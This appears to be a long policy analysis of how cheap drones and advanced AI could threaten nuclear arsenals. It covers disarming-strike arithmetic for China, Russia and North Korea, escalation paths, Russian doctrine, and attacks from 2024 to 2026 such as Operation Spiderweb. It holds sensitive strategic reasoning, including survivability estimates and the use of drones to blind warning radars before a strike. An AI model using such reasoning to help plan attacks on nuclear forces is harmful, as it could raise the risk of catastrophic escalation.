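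An attacker would also have to know how many warheads North Korea has. Kristensen and Korda think it has assembled about 60 but may have enough material for at least 90, so even an attacker that had destroyed 60 could not be sure that none were left. They know of no public evidence that North Korea has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles. The United States might therefore fear the surviving warheads less than South Korea or Japan would, since both are within reach of North Korea's shorter-range missiles.

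Of the arsenals compared here, these two come closest to being vulnerable to cheap weapons. The danger comes mainly from concentrating warheads or launchers at a few sites, and an attacker would need excellent intelligence to exploit that concentration.

### Drones as the first wave of a larger attack

Drones could do more harm if nuclear or heavy conventional missiles followed them. If drones destroyed half the launchers in their garrisons, and missiles then destroyed 80 per cent of the rest, a tenth would survive, compared with a fifth after an attack by the missiles alone. Of China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers, 13 would survive instead of 26. The drones would not reduce the number of silos, and destroying each silo would still take two nuclear warheads.

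Drones might also delay the launch of silo missiles long enough for the attacker's warheads to reach them. The US Department of Defense believes that China's warning satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, after which large ground radars probably confirm the attack. These radars are fixed and have little protection, so drones might disable them just when leaders needed that confirmation.

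A few minutes could affect whether a state can retaliate. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in less than ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed alongside Lalwani by 80,000 Hours, said that a cyberattack might similarly give an attacker more time.

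Exploding drones would warn the victim of an attack. If they struck an hour before the missiles, they would have time to destroy more launchers, but the victim would have time to disperse the others and prepare its silos. Striking at the same moment as the missiles would give the attacker little advantage. The drones would also have to reach bases thousands of kilometres apart almost simultaneously. One of the trucks in Operation Spiderweb exploded on the way to its base, and a similar accident in a disarming strike could reveal the whole plan.

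### Would advanced AI make a disarming strike practical?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that advanced AI might locate every mobile launcher, reveal submarines or make a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. But it lists next-generation drones among the weapons that could bring sweeping advantages "without nullifying an adversary's nuclear deterrent". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that small drones steered by AI could knock out command systems and nuclear weapons fast enough to endanger a second strike. Based on the calculations for Russia and China, such drones seem to be a plausible threat to garrisons and radars, but not to silos or submarines at sea.

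*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that cheap weapons could disarm a nuclear state. It argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. An attacker has to stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the engineering and make military equipment ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford large fleets of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors in orbit.

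In missile defence, if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. The advantage would shift to the defender if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. In the longer version of his argument, Pimpale puts the current American system at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would give a 96 per cent chance of stopping it, but would use up the whole stock on 11 warheads and leave a 37 per cent chance that at least one got through. The United States could not now stop even the 30 warheads that CSIS expects China to have left.

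Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold saving comes partly from the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production and operations 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale answers that purchased parts are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. A device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. This makes large savings plausible but doesn't establish that they would be tenfold.

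Even with very capable AI, the leading country would still need time to build and launch its satellites, and Pimpale accepts that the pace of physical experiments would eventually limit the research. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike.

The victim might respond even more slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI revealed a flaw in the design, replacing the fleet could take decades.

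Lalwani and Winter-Levy reply that many countermeasures are quick and cheap. A state can put netting over roads, build decoy launchers, drive the real ones faster or play recordings of submarines underwater, all without matching its rival's AI. The attacker has to find every target at the same time, and it cannot rehearse against the real ones. It could test its malware only on a model of the enemy's network, and that model would be only as good as its knowledge of a closely guarded system. Lalwani asked whether an American president would trust an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

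AI may also help a state hide its retaliatory forces. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the analyst Edward Geist argues that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", improving deception more than detection.

These replies are strongest if progress is gradual enough for the victim to notice and respond. Lalwani conceded that a very fast AI takeoff could change the calculation. But a disarming strike of the kind Pimpale describes would use satellites to find launchers and nuclear missiles to attack silos. Cheap drones would have only a supporting role, mainly under water.

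### Why leaders may lose confidence first

A cautious defender and a cautious attacker can reach opposite conclusions about the same force. Suppose China's analysts think an attacker would probably find half of its 132 mobile intercontinental launchers and destroy 60 per cent of those it found. About 92 would survive. A planner preparing for the worst might raise both figures to 95 per cent, which would leave 13. If only four-fifths of those missiles worked and American defences stopped half of the working ones, about five would reach their targets.

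None of these pessimistic assumptions is absurd alone, but together they cut the estimate from 92 to five. An attacker's planner would make the opposite assumptions and prepare for 92 or more. The attacker may therefore be thoroughly deterred while the defender believes its deterrent is failing.

The defender can test its missiles and exercise its crews, but not against sensors and software that an enemy keeps secret, so it has no good way to know whether its forces would survive an attack. A submarine crew that has noticed nobody following it may still have been followed. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find submerged submarines reliably could erode confidence in assured retaliation. A government that merely suspected its enemy had such a system would have much the same doubt.

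Acton and Panda expect American planners to worry more about survivability as other countries acquire technologies that the United States once had almost to itself, such as conventional precision weapons. They think new technology threatens command systems even more than the nuclear weapons themselves. Pimpale expects states to enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning because they believe AI might undermine retaliation. He expects this to happen before anyone has built the systems he describes.

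China may already have followed this pattern. Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that threats to China's ability to retaliate could push it to expand its force or adopt launch on warning. China's stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2019 to about 600 in January 2025, and the country has been building an early-warning system. Analysts disagree about how much of this expansion comes from fear of a disarming strike and how much from a desire for great-power status. Most of it took place before Ukraine's drones destroyed bombers in Operation Spiderweb.

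## How a non-nuclear strike could lead to nuclear use

A government that doubts its ability to retaliate can spend years enlarging its arsenal, but if its nuclear forces are attacked during a war, it may have only hours or minutes to decide what the attack means. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a government or its forces take a step towards nuclear war without intending or expecting to. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a major conventional war could push the superpowers' leaders into "decisions they neither intend nor wish to make". The article dealt with NATO's northern flank, near the Soviet submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula.

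The danger is greatest where nuclear and conventional missions share bases, vehicles or sensors, so that a strike on one also hits the other. Analysts call this entanglement. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives several examples besides Russia's dual-capable bombers. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Some American and Russian ports host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons. American early-warning satellites and radars also support defences against conventional missiles.

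All three countries appear to plan attacks on such targets in a conventional war to weaken the enemy's conventional forces. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) calls these "incidental attacks" when they hit shared warning or communications systems. He expected them to become more likely and more harmful, partly because the United States had cut backup systems after the Cold War to save money.

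### Retaliation for crossing a declared limit

The most direct path begins when a government announces that it may respond to certain attacks with nuclear weapons. An enemy then carries out such an attack, and the government identifies the attacker and decides that using a nuclear weapon is better than any other response.

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked two of Russia's early-warning radar sites. Russia's doctrine at the time allowed for nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command system. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) thought Russia was unlikely to respond with nuclear weapons because doing so would be so disproportionate. He considered it more plausible that Russia would step up its nuclear threats or raise the alert level of its forces. The United States made a threat similar to the one in Russia's doctrine in its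 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The Biden administration did not repeat that threat, but it did not rule out a nuclear response either.

A government can also decide that an attack does not meet its own threshold for nuclear use. Pavel Podvig told Meduza that Russian doctrine could not justify a nuclear reply to Operation Spiderweb, because the operation threatened neither Russia's sovereignty and territory nor its ability to retaliate. But a leader who has let several attacks pass may feel more pressure to answer the next one.

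Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025) point out in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* that a state afraid of losing its arsenal cannot easily risk a limited nuclear strike, because the enemy might respond by attacking its remaining weapons. Even fitting warheads to a few missiles as a warning could provoke that attack. Drones that made Russia's force look vulnerable could therefore make a limited nuclear response less attractive to Russia and a large one more attractive.

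### Pressure to use weapons before losing them

A state might also use nuclear weapons because it fears that it will soon be unable to. Its leaders would have to believe that the non-nuclear attack had endangered their ability to retaliate, that waiting would endanger it further, and that a nuclear launch would help them more than dispersing their forces or negotiating.

Acton and colleagues expect Russia would first send mobile missiles into the field, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use. The United States might mistake any of these steps for preparations to strike first, and respond in a way that confirmed Russian fears. In extreme circumstances, Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping its attacks. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and almost all Chinese analysts trust the pledge. But if China dispersed its missiles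 to protect them, the United States could misread that step too.

A non-nuclear strike is more likely to lead to nuclear use if leaders expect to lose much of their nuclear force. Even a drone attack far more successful than any so far would probably leave Russia with hundreds of deployed warheads, and Russian leaders who believed that would have little reason to launch quickly. Pakistani or North Korean leaders might have more reason to if most of their warheads were at a few sites. According to Kaushal and Dolzikova, states that fear a first strike tend to adopt launch on warning, although China has long been an exception.

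The risk of nuclear use also depends on whether the attacker has nuclear weapons. Ukraine has none, so a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine would not protect Russia from nuclear attack. For a Ukrainian attack to give Russia a self-protective reason to use nuclear weapons, Russian leaders would also have to fear that the United States was about to exploit the damage. In a war between India and Pakistan, either side could have such a reason without fearing a third country, because a strike on the other could destroy nuclear weapons that threatened it.

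### A conventional attack mistaken for the start of a nuclear one

Acton and colleagues use the term "misinterpreted warning" for the mistaken belief that a conventional attack is preparation for a nuclear one. In their example, China attacks American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past regional defences. The United States concludes that China is trying to disable the defences that protect American cities from a small nuclear strike. This would lead to nuclear use only if American leaders rejected the conventional explanation, expected a nuclear attack very soon and acted before better evidence arrived.

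Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows when a government is most likely to make this mistake. Let a be its estimate, before the attack, of the chance that the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons. Let h be the chance that an enemy planning nuclear use would first attack this particular target, and c the chance that an enemy with no such plan would attack it anyway. After the attack, the estimate should rise to

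a × h / (a × h + (1 − a) × c).

The table sets h at 50 per cent. The other values are also illustrative.

| Chance that an enemy with no nuclear plans would attack the target (c) | New estimate, if a was 0.01% | New estimate, if a was 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 83% |

In the threshold model, a state prefers to strike first once it is 90 per cent sure that an enemy with a secure force will attack, or 30 per cent sure if the enemy's force is vulnerable. None of the estimates in the middle column comes near either threshold. In a crisis, when leaders already think there is a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear attack, two of the estimates exceed the 30 per cent threshold. A non-nuclear strike is most alarming when leaders already fear a nuclear attack and can see no ordinary military reason for the strike.

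Most of the debate about confusing conventional and nuclear weapons concerns weapons already in flight. Acton argues in *Is It a Nuke?* that confusion before launch could be more dangerous, partly because it can last much longer and give governments time to act on it. A slow propeller-driven drone is hard to mistake for a nuclear missile. Leaders are more likely to misjudge what will follow the drones, since a disarming nuclear strike might begin with drone attacks on radars and garrisons. Waiting would help them judge, because any missiles would probably follow within minutes or hours. Each hour without missiles would make it less likely that the drones were the start of a nuclear strike.

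### Damage to warning and communications

Leaders who lose part of their warning system may no longer be sure of detecting an attack in time. They might then prepare missiles for faster launch or act on weaker evidence. Nuclear use would still require a further event, such as a false alarm, that they would have dismissed with the system intact.

Suppose that satellites and ground radars each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand, independently. Both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. A government that normally waits for both to agree, but acts on the radars alone after losing its satellites, makes a mistaken launch a thousand times more likely. It can avoid this by keeping its standard of evidence, but it is then more likely to miss a real attack. Acton and colleagues describe a case between these two choices. If the United States attacked Russia's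 warning satellites, Russia might begin the launch sequence for its missiles, so that it could fire very quickly if its radars then detected an attack or stopped working.

The United States might face a different pressure. Its nuclear strategy includes attacking enemy nuclear forces during a war to reduce the damage they could do. Such attacks require sensors and communications good enough to find mobile missiles. American leaders who were losing those systems might think they had to attack soon or give up the chance, even if they did not expect the enemy to use nuclear weapons first. Acton and colleagues call this the damage-limitation window.

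Ukraine's attacks of May 2024 are the clearest real test of what happens when cheap weapons hit a nuclear warning system. On 22 May drones damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir, in southern Russia, according to Liang's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (2024). A few days later Ukraine attacked a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Satellite images showed signs of fire around the site but no visible damage to the radar.

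Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored their forces in the south and tracked their drones and missiles. Acton found this partly plausible for the Armavir radar, which could probably detect American-supplied ATACMS ballistic missiles over Crimea and a small part of southern Ukraine. But those missiles had been getting through Russian defences while the radar was working, so destroying it would have helped Ukraine little. He saw no direct military benefit in attacking the Orsk radar, which faces Kazakhstan. By the reasoning behind the Bayes table, the attack on Orsk was therefore more alarming, even though it failed.

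Anchorage Daily News' *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024) reported that American officials feared the strikes could "dangerously unsettle Moscow" and had told Ukraine so. Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia’s nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* argued that the attack on Armavir could have provoked a harsh response, and that Russia needed a comprehensive warning system in space. Acton thought the damage would make little difference because Russia had enough overlapping coverage. He was more worried that Russia would expect further attacks, since Ukraine had shown that it considered such radars legitimate targets.

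Two years later, Ukraine hit a Tu-142MR, an aircraft built to pass orders to submarines. It trails a very long wire antenna and transmits at very low frequencies, which can reach submerged boats. The Aviationist's *Rare Russian Tu-142MR Submarine Communications Aircraft Reportedly Destroyed In Ukrainian Drone Strike* (2026) reported on 30 May 2026 that drones had destroyed one, along with an anti-submarine version, at Taganrog in southern Russia. The aviation writer Piotr Butowski identified the Tu-142MR in Ukrainian video by a forward-pointing pod on its tail fin. Russia has few of these aircraft. Estimates of the number built range from about seven to 14.

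Kohanets reports in *Ukrainian Drone Strike Hits Two Russia’s Tu-142 at Rostov Airfield* that satellite images taken on 1 June confirm both aircraft were destroyed. Neither was in service. Militarnyi's *Tu-142 Aircraft Stored Since 2011 Moved Within a Month Before UFS Strike* used older photographs and satellite images to establish that both had been in storage at the Taganrog plant for about 15 years. Between 27 April and 19 May, Russian crews moved three of the four Tu-142s stored there. The crews may have been preparing to restore the aircraft, moving them somewhere safer or setting them out as decoys.

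Lars Peder Haga of Norway's Air Force Academy thought instead that the aircraft were probably near the end of a modernisation and had started test flights, according to The Barents Observer's *Wiped out Tu-142MR could be a significant blow to the Northern Fleet*. That is hard to reconcile with satellite images showing that they had not moved from their storage places by mid-April. Ukraine most likely destroyed a real relay aircraft that was not in use, which deprived Russia of a possible spare but did not interrupt its contact with submarines.

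The attack still showed that working relay aircraft are vulnerable on the ground, where a Tu-142MR is as easy to destroy as the Tu-95 bomber it is based on. In 2019, Acton rated airborne command systems as the least vulnerable means of communication and thought threatening them in flight would take new long-range interceptors.

### Blaming the wrong government

Leaders can also retaliate against a state that had nothing to do with an attack. They may not know who launched the weapons, or they may know but wrongly believe that another state gave the orders. For either to lead to retaliation, they would have to treat the state they blame as the main enemy and respond before an investigation or a private message changed their minds.

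After the radar strikes, Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, speculated that the United States had known about the attacks or even directed them, according to Liang. Acton thought the idea that the United States had ordered the strike was absurd, but he was far from certain that the Russian government would agree. If Russian leaders believed that the United States was using Ukraine to blind them before a possible nuclear war, they would see a Ukrainian drone attack as an American one.

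American denials may do little to reassure Russia. On 15 May 2024, a week before the attack on Armavir, the US secretary of state said that the United States had "not encouraged or enabled strikes outside of Ukraine". If Russia already suspected American involvement, it would expect this denial whether or not it was true. Podvig thinks the United States probably warned Ukraine privately against attacking certain targets. Such warnings could reduce the number of attacks like the one on Armavir, but they might also strengthen the Russian belief that Washington controls what Ukraine hits.

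Cold War strategists worried that a third party might attack one nuclear state to start a war between two. The victim can roughly trace a ballistic missile's origin from its trajectory, but would learn much less from a quadcopter released from a lorry inside its own territory, whose parts may be sold worldwide. No third party is known to have attacked nuclear forces in this way. Anyone attempting it would need an undercover network like Ukraine's, and would have to hope that the victim acted before finding out who was responsible. A small drone attack leaves most large arsenals intact, so the victim has time to investigate.

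### A nuclear target that nobody chose

An autonomous weapon could hit a nuclear system even though nobody intended to attack one. For this to lead to nuclear use, someone would have to release the weapon where nuclear and conventional systems were mixed, its software would have to select the nuclear system with no person able to stop it, and the victim would have to believe the strike was deliberate.

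People can make the same mistake without autonomous weapons. Acton and colleagues warn that American forces might destroy Chinese nuclear missiles because they resemble conventional ones, or shoot down Russian nuclear-armed bombers because they appear to be on a conventional raid. Better recognition software cannot prevent this mistake if nuclear and conventional weapons look identical from outside, as two DF-26 launchers with different warheads might.

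Cheap weapons increase the risk because they can be used in large numbers. If each of 200 drones had a 1 per cent chance of attacking a nuclear launcher by mistake, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87 per cent. A weapon may also hit something its designers never considered, as when jammed Russian drones hit Kyiv more or less at random.

A submarine's crew may be unable to tell whether an uncrewed underwater vehicle is hunting attack submarines or ballistic-missile submarines. Acton and colleagues warn that navies could use these vehicles more aggressively than crewed vessels because no lives are at risk on board.

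The attacker can prevent some accidents by keeping autonomous weapons away from known nuclear bases and requiring a person to approve each target. After an accident, the attacker could admit the mistake, but the victim might not believe it, especially if the weapon kept no record of why it chose the target. A single mistaken strike by a small drone would do little harm to most nuclear forces, so it would probably lead to nuclear use only if leaders already feared a larger attack. No such accident has become public, which makes this the most speculative of the six paths.

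### Why some targets are more dangerous than others

Fabian Hoffmann argued in Missile Matters that strikes on Russia's bombers are inherently less escalatory than strikes on more important parts of its nuclear force. If Ukraine destroyed a ballistic-missile submarine in dock for maintenance, he wrote, Russia would see it as crossing a significant threshold, and Western governments would almost certainly be very concerned.

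Warhead numbers support part of his argument. A Russian ballistic-missile submarine carries about 59 warheads on average. The 200 at bomber bases come to about three for each of the 67 Tu-95s and Tu-160s that Russia had before Spiderweb, so one submarine carries nearly three times as many as the seven Tu-95s that Ukraine destroyed. But losing one submarine would not endanger Russia's second strike, because 59 warheads are about 3 per cent of Russia's deployed total and a boat undergoing maintenance might have none on board.

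A better reason to expect a strong reaction is that ballistic-missile submarines play no part in the war in Ukraine. Russia's bombers fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Russian leaders can easily see why Ukraine attacks them. They would struggle to explain an attack on a submarine that carries only nuclear missiles in the same way. Podvig doubts that such an attack would help Ukraine on the battlefield. If he is right, Ukraine has a reason not to attempt one, but an attack would also look more sinister to Russian leaders.

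The following order, from least to most dangerous, is a judgement based on these considerations and applies to a large force like Russia's.

| Target | Conventional reason to attack it | Likely effect on retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Stored aircraft | Weak | Almost none |
| Bombers used in conventional raids | Strong | Small |
| One early-warning radar | Weak to moderate | Small if other sensors cover the gap |
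| One ballistic-missile submarine in port | Very weak | Small at first, but very slow to replace |
| Many launchers or submarines at once | Very weak | Large |
| Several radars and command links at once | Moderate in a war between great powers | Leaders might not detect an attack or be able to order a reply |

The order could be different for a small force. Pakistan has a much smaller arsenal than Russia, so it might fear losing its aircraft much more. Timing can also matter more than the target. Attacking one radar during a nuclear crisis could be more dangerous than destroying a submarine in calmer times.

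### Why leaders might wait

Sceptics can point out that leaders of nuclear states have usually held back from using nuclear weapons when they were attacked or thought they might be. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, but neither Israel nor Britain used nuclear weapons. In 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked as if it might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin did not order a launch. Russia also did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine struck its early-warning radars in 2024 or its bombers in Operation Spiderweb in 2025.

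Leaders also have a good reason to wait before launching. Responding to a false alarm would start a nuclear war for nothing, and a president with hundreds of secure warheads can still retaliate if the attack turns out to be real. This argument is strong for the United States and Russia, at least while their leaders trust their command systems. It is weaker for a state that could lose most of its warheads at a few storage sites.

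The historical record is too short to establish that the risk is very low. Even ten comparable incidents without nuclear use would not rule out a risk as high as 26 per cent per incident by the usual statistical test, because at that risk all ten would still end without nuclear use about 5 per cent of the time. Few of the known cases involved an attack on nuclear forces, and none combined serious damage to a warning system with a crisis in which leaders expected nuclear war. Acton similarly writes of Armavir that an uneventful outcome "should not obscure the potential dangers".

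Experiments could provide some of the missing evidence about how people would react to drone attacks on nuclear forces, but no public wargame or survey seems to have tested this specifically. A survey of ordinary citizens would give some indication of the public pressure a government would face after such an attack. It would be weaker evidence of how the few officials in charge would respond with incomplete information and very little time.

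## How nuclear-armed states have responded to attacks so far

No state has used a nuclear weapon in response to an attack on its nuclear forces. Most of the recent evidence comes from Russia, which published its conditions for nuclear use about six months before Operation Spiderweb.

### What Russian doctrine allows

President Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English text, states that Russia "reserves the right" to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack with weapons of mass destruction on Russia or its allies, or a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that creates "a critical threat to their sovereignty and (or) territorial integrity".

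Russia's nuclear doctrine lists five conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and two of them are relevant to cheap weapons. One is an enemy attack on critical state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. The other is reliable data that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and crossed Russia's border.

Russia's doctrine permits nuclear use in these situations but never requires it. The president decides, and one of the doctrine's stated principles is to keep an enemy uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use.

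The text does not name bombers, submarines or missiles as protected targets either. To meet the infrastructure condition, an attack has to damage something Russia needs in order to retaliate, such as a command centre or several warning radars. The loss of about a dozen bombers is far from enough. The border condition does not fit Spiderweb, because the quadcopters took off inside Russia. It fits Ukraine's ordinary long-range drone raids much better, but Russia has not answered those with nuclear weapons.

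Russia has changed its declared threshold for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons several times. The table's entries up to 2010 come from Kaushal and Dolzikova, and the 2020 entry comes from the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

| Year | Conventional attack that could bring a nuclear response |
|---|---|
| 1997 | One that puts the existence of the Russian state at risk |
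| 2000 | A large-scale attack in situations "critical to the national security" of Russia |
| 2010 | One that puts the existence of the state at risk |
| 2020 | One that threatens "the very existence of the state" |
| 2024 | One that creates a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity |

Russia's 2024 threshold for nuclear use is lower than its 2020 one, since a state can lose territory without ceasing to exist. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* argues that the change is an attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine and does not increase the danger of nuclear use in this war. Ifri, a French research institute, noted in October 2025 that experts still disagreed about how significant the new doctrine was.

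### The response to Spiderweb

After Ukraine's drone attack on 1 June 2025, Russian officials said that military options were "on the table", according to the BBC's *Putin will seek revenge for Ukraine drone attack, warns Trump*. Putin and President Donald Trump spoke by telephone on 4 June, and Trump said afterwards that Putin had told him "very strongly, that he will have to respond". Russian officials declined to confirm this that night, so the threat is known only from Trump's account, which did not mention nuclear weapons.

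Putin's aide Yury Ushakov said Trump told Putin during the call that the United States had received no warning of the attack. The doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack. Russia could have used that clause to blame the United States, but Ushakov repeated the American denial instead.

On the night of 5–6 June, Russia launched 407 attack drones and 44 missiles at Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian World Congress' *Russia terrorizes Kyiv with missiles and drones, killing 4, injuring 20*. The Russian Defence Ministry called the strike a response to "terrorist acts by the Kyiv regime" and said it had targeted design bureaus, arms factories and similar sites. The Insider considers "terrorist acts" a likely reference to the attack on the airfields. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, used nearly the same words as the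 ministry, according to Censor.NET's *Kremlin on massive strike against Ukraine*. Ukrainian media linked the strike to the airfield attack more firmly, as in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia claims nighttime strikes on Ukraine were retaliation for Operation Spider's Web* (2025).

It is hard to tell how much of the strike was retaliation. Russia had already stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian cities in late May and might have launched a large raid that week anyway. American officials thought the main response was still to come and expected it to be "vicious and unrelenting", according to a Reuters report in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider’s Web yet to come* (2025). The air raids continued, but Russia was launching them regularly, and outsiders cannot tell which ones it launched because of Spiderweb.

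Russia's denials may have made restraint easier. The government never admitted losing an aircraft, so it did not have to explain to the public why it had not used nuclear weapons in response to losing part of its nuclear force. Putin had still said nothing in public about the attack when Russia struck back on 6 June, according to the Kyiv Independent.

### From Novorossiysk to Savasleyka

Russia also denied any damage after the underwater drone attack at Novorossiysk in December 2025. In 2026 Ukraine destroyed or damaged more aircraft connected with Russia's nuclear forces, but Russia gave reasons other than these losses for its large raids.

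In May 2026 Russia fired about 90 missiles and 600 drones in a single attack. One of the missiles was an Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile that can also carry nuclear warheads, so the launch may have been partly a nuclear signal. But Russia's Defence Ministry said the attack was a response to Ukrainian strikes on civilian targets in Russia, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia carries out massive attack on Kyiv region, including Oreshnik missile strike* (2026).

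Russia launched another large strike on the night of 1–2 June, days after Ukrainian drones destroyed the Tu-142MR submarine-communications aircraft at Taganrog. The Defence Ministry again spoke of "terrorist acts". The strike may not have been retaliation for the aircraft, because the Kremlin had already threatened "systematic strikes" on Kyiv the week before. Its stated reason was a drone attack that it said had killed 21 people in a student dormitory in Russian-held Luhansk, according to The Star's *Russia says its overnight Ukraine strike was a response* (2026). Since the ministry used the same phrase about the dormitory attack, its use in June 2025 is weak evidence that Russia treated the loss of nuclear-capable bombers as a special provocation.

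Russia made no immediate comment on the November 2026 attack on the Savasleyka air base, where some of the aircraft can carry the nuclear-capable Kinzhal missile. Pro-war Russian bloggers were angry mainly at their own side's defences. *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* (Cole, 2026) quotes one who mocked the practice of putting tyres around the aircraft to protect them.

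Russia continued to make nuclear threats through the autumn, often over matters other than the attacks. In one, it warned NATO countries that it was ready to use nuclear weapons if they blockaded Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic. On 1 October the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, asked them not to see the warning as confrontational, according to DSnews. RIA Novosti reported that he said the same day that Russia was not thinking about using nuclear weapons. He also said that using them against European countries would contradict Russian doctrine, according to Vedomosti.

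Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote in a law journal on 23 November that Russia had a right, and in some cases a duty, to protect its security by every means, including nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine contains no such duty. Medvedev added that Ukraine and the West had already created situations in which the doctrine would allow nuclear use, but that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for it.

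The Institute for the Study of War thinks such threats are meant to make Western governments restrain Ukraine, according to vlasti.net's summary of its assessment. The institute judges that years of Ukrainian strikes on Russian territory have not made Russian nuclear use more likely.

On 5 December, RIA Novosti reported Peskov's reaction to a *Financial Times* article in which a former Kremlin official described an intention to use nuclear weapons because of a possible war with Europe. Peskov advised journalists to listen to officials only while they are in office. He did not answer the claim itself, which was not about attacks on bombers.

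### India, Pakistan and Israel

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought their most serious conflict since 1999. Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's leaders could have seen that strike as a threat to their command system, but there is no good public evidence that India attacked missile launchers or warhead stores. According to Albertson, Amato and colleagues of the Atlantic Council, Pakistan's prime minister summoned the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear arsenal. Calling such a meeting can serve as a warning without any change to the nuclear forces.

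In March 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, Iran targeted the reactor at Dimona where Israel produces plutonium. In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Rose Gottemoeller notes that Israel's official comments contained nothing like a nuclear threat. The reactor makes material for future weapons, so destroying it would leave Israel's existing weapons and delivery systems intact. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons and had declared no threshold for using them. It was also already bombing Iran heavily, so it had other ways to respond.

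| Attack | How far it was an attack on nuclear forces |
|---|---|
| Radars at Armavir and Orsk, May 2024 | Directly, but on a warning system with overlapping coverage |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Indirectly, through strikes near a nuclear headquarters |
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Directly, but on the part that contributes least to retaliation |
| Submarine at Novorossiysk, December 2025 | Hardly at all, since the boat carried no nuclear ballistic missiles |
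| Dimona, March 2026 | On a production site, not on weapons or delivery systems |
| Tu-142MR at Taganrog, May 2026 | On a communications aircraft that was out of service |
| Two Tu-95s at Engels-2, July and August 2026 | Directly, but on very few bombers |
| Savasleyka, November 2026 | Partly, with the losses still uncertain |

### Are nuclear threats losing their power to deter?

Gottemoeller draws the boldest conclusion from these events, that the threat of nuclear punishment is weakening. Russia had hoped that the possibility of a nuclear response would make Ukraine hesitate to attack its strategic forces, but in Operation Spiderweb, she writes, Ukraine "tested Russian ambiguity and found it to be a cover for caution". Iran and its allies likewise attacked Israel despite its nuclear weapons. She concludes that states should rely more on deterrence by denial, protecting their nuclear bases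 well enough to make an attack look futile. She also considers empty threats dangerous, because a government that has made one either loses credibility or faces great pressure to carry it out.

She does not think nuclear weapons have become useless. Russia has avoided attacking NATO territory, and NATO has increased its aid to Ukraine in careful steps. The danger of nuclear war also led the United States to help end the fighting between India and Pakistan.

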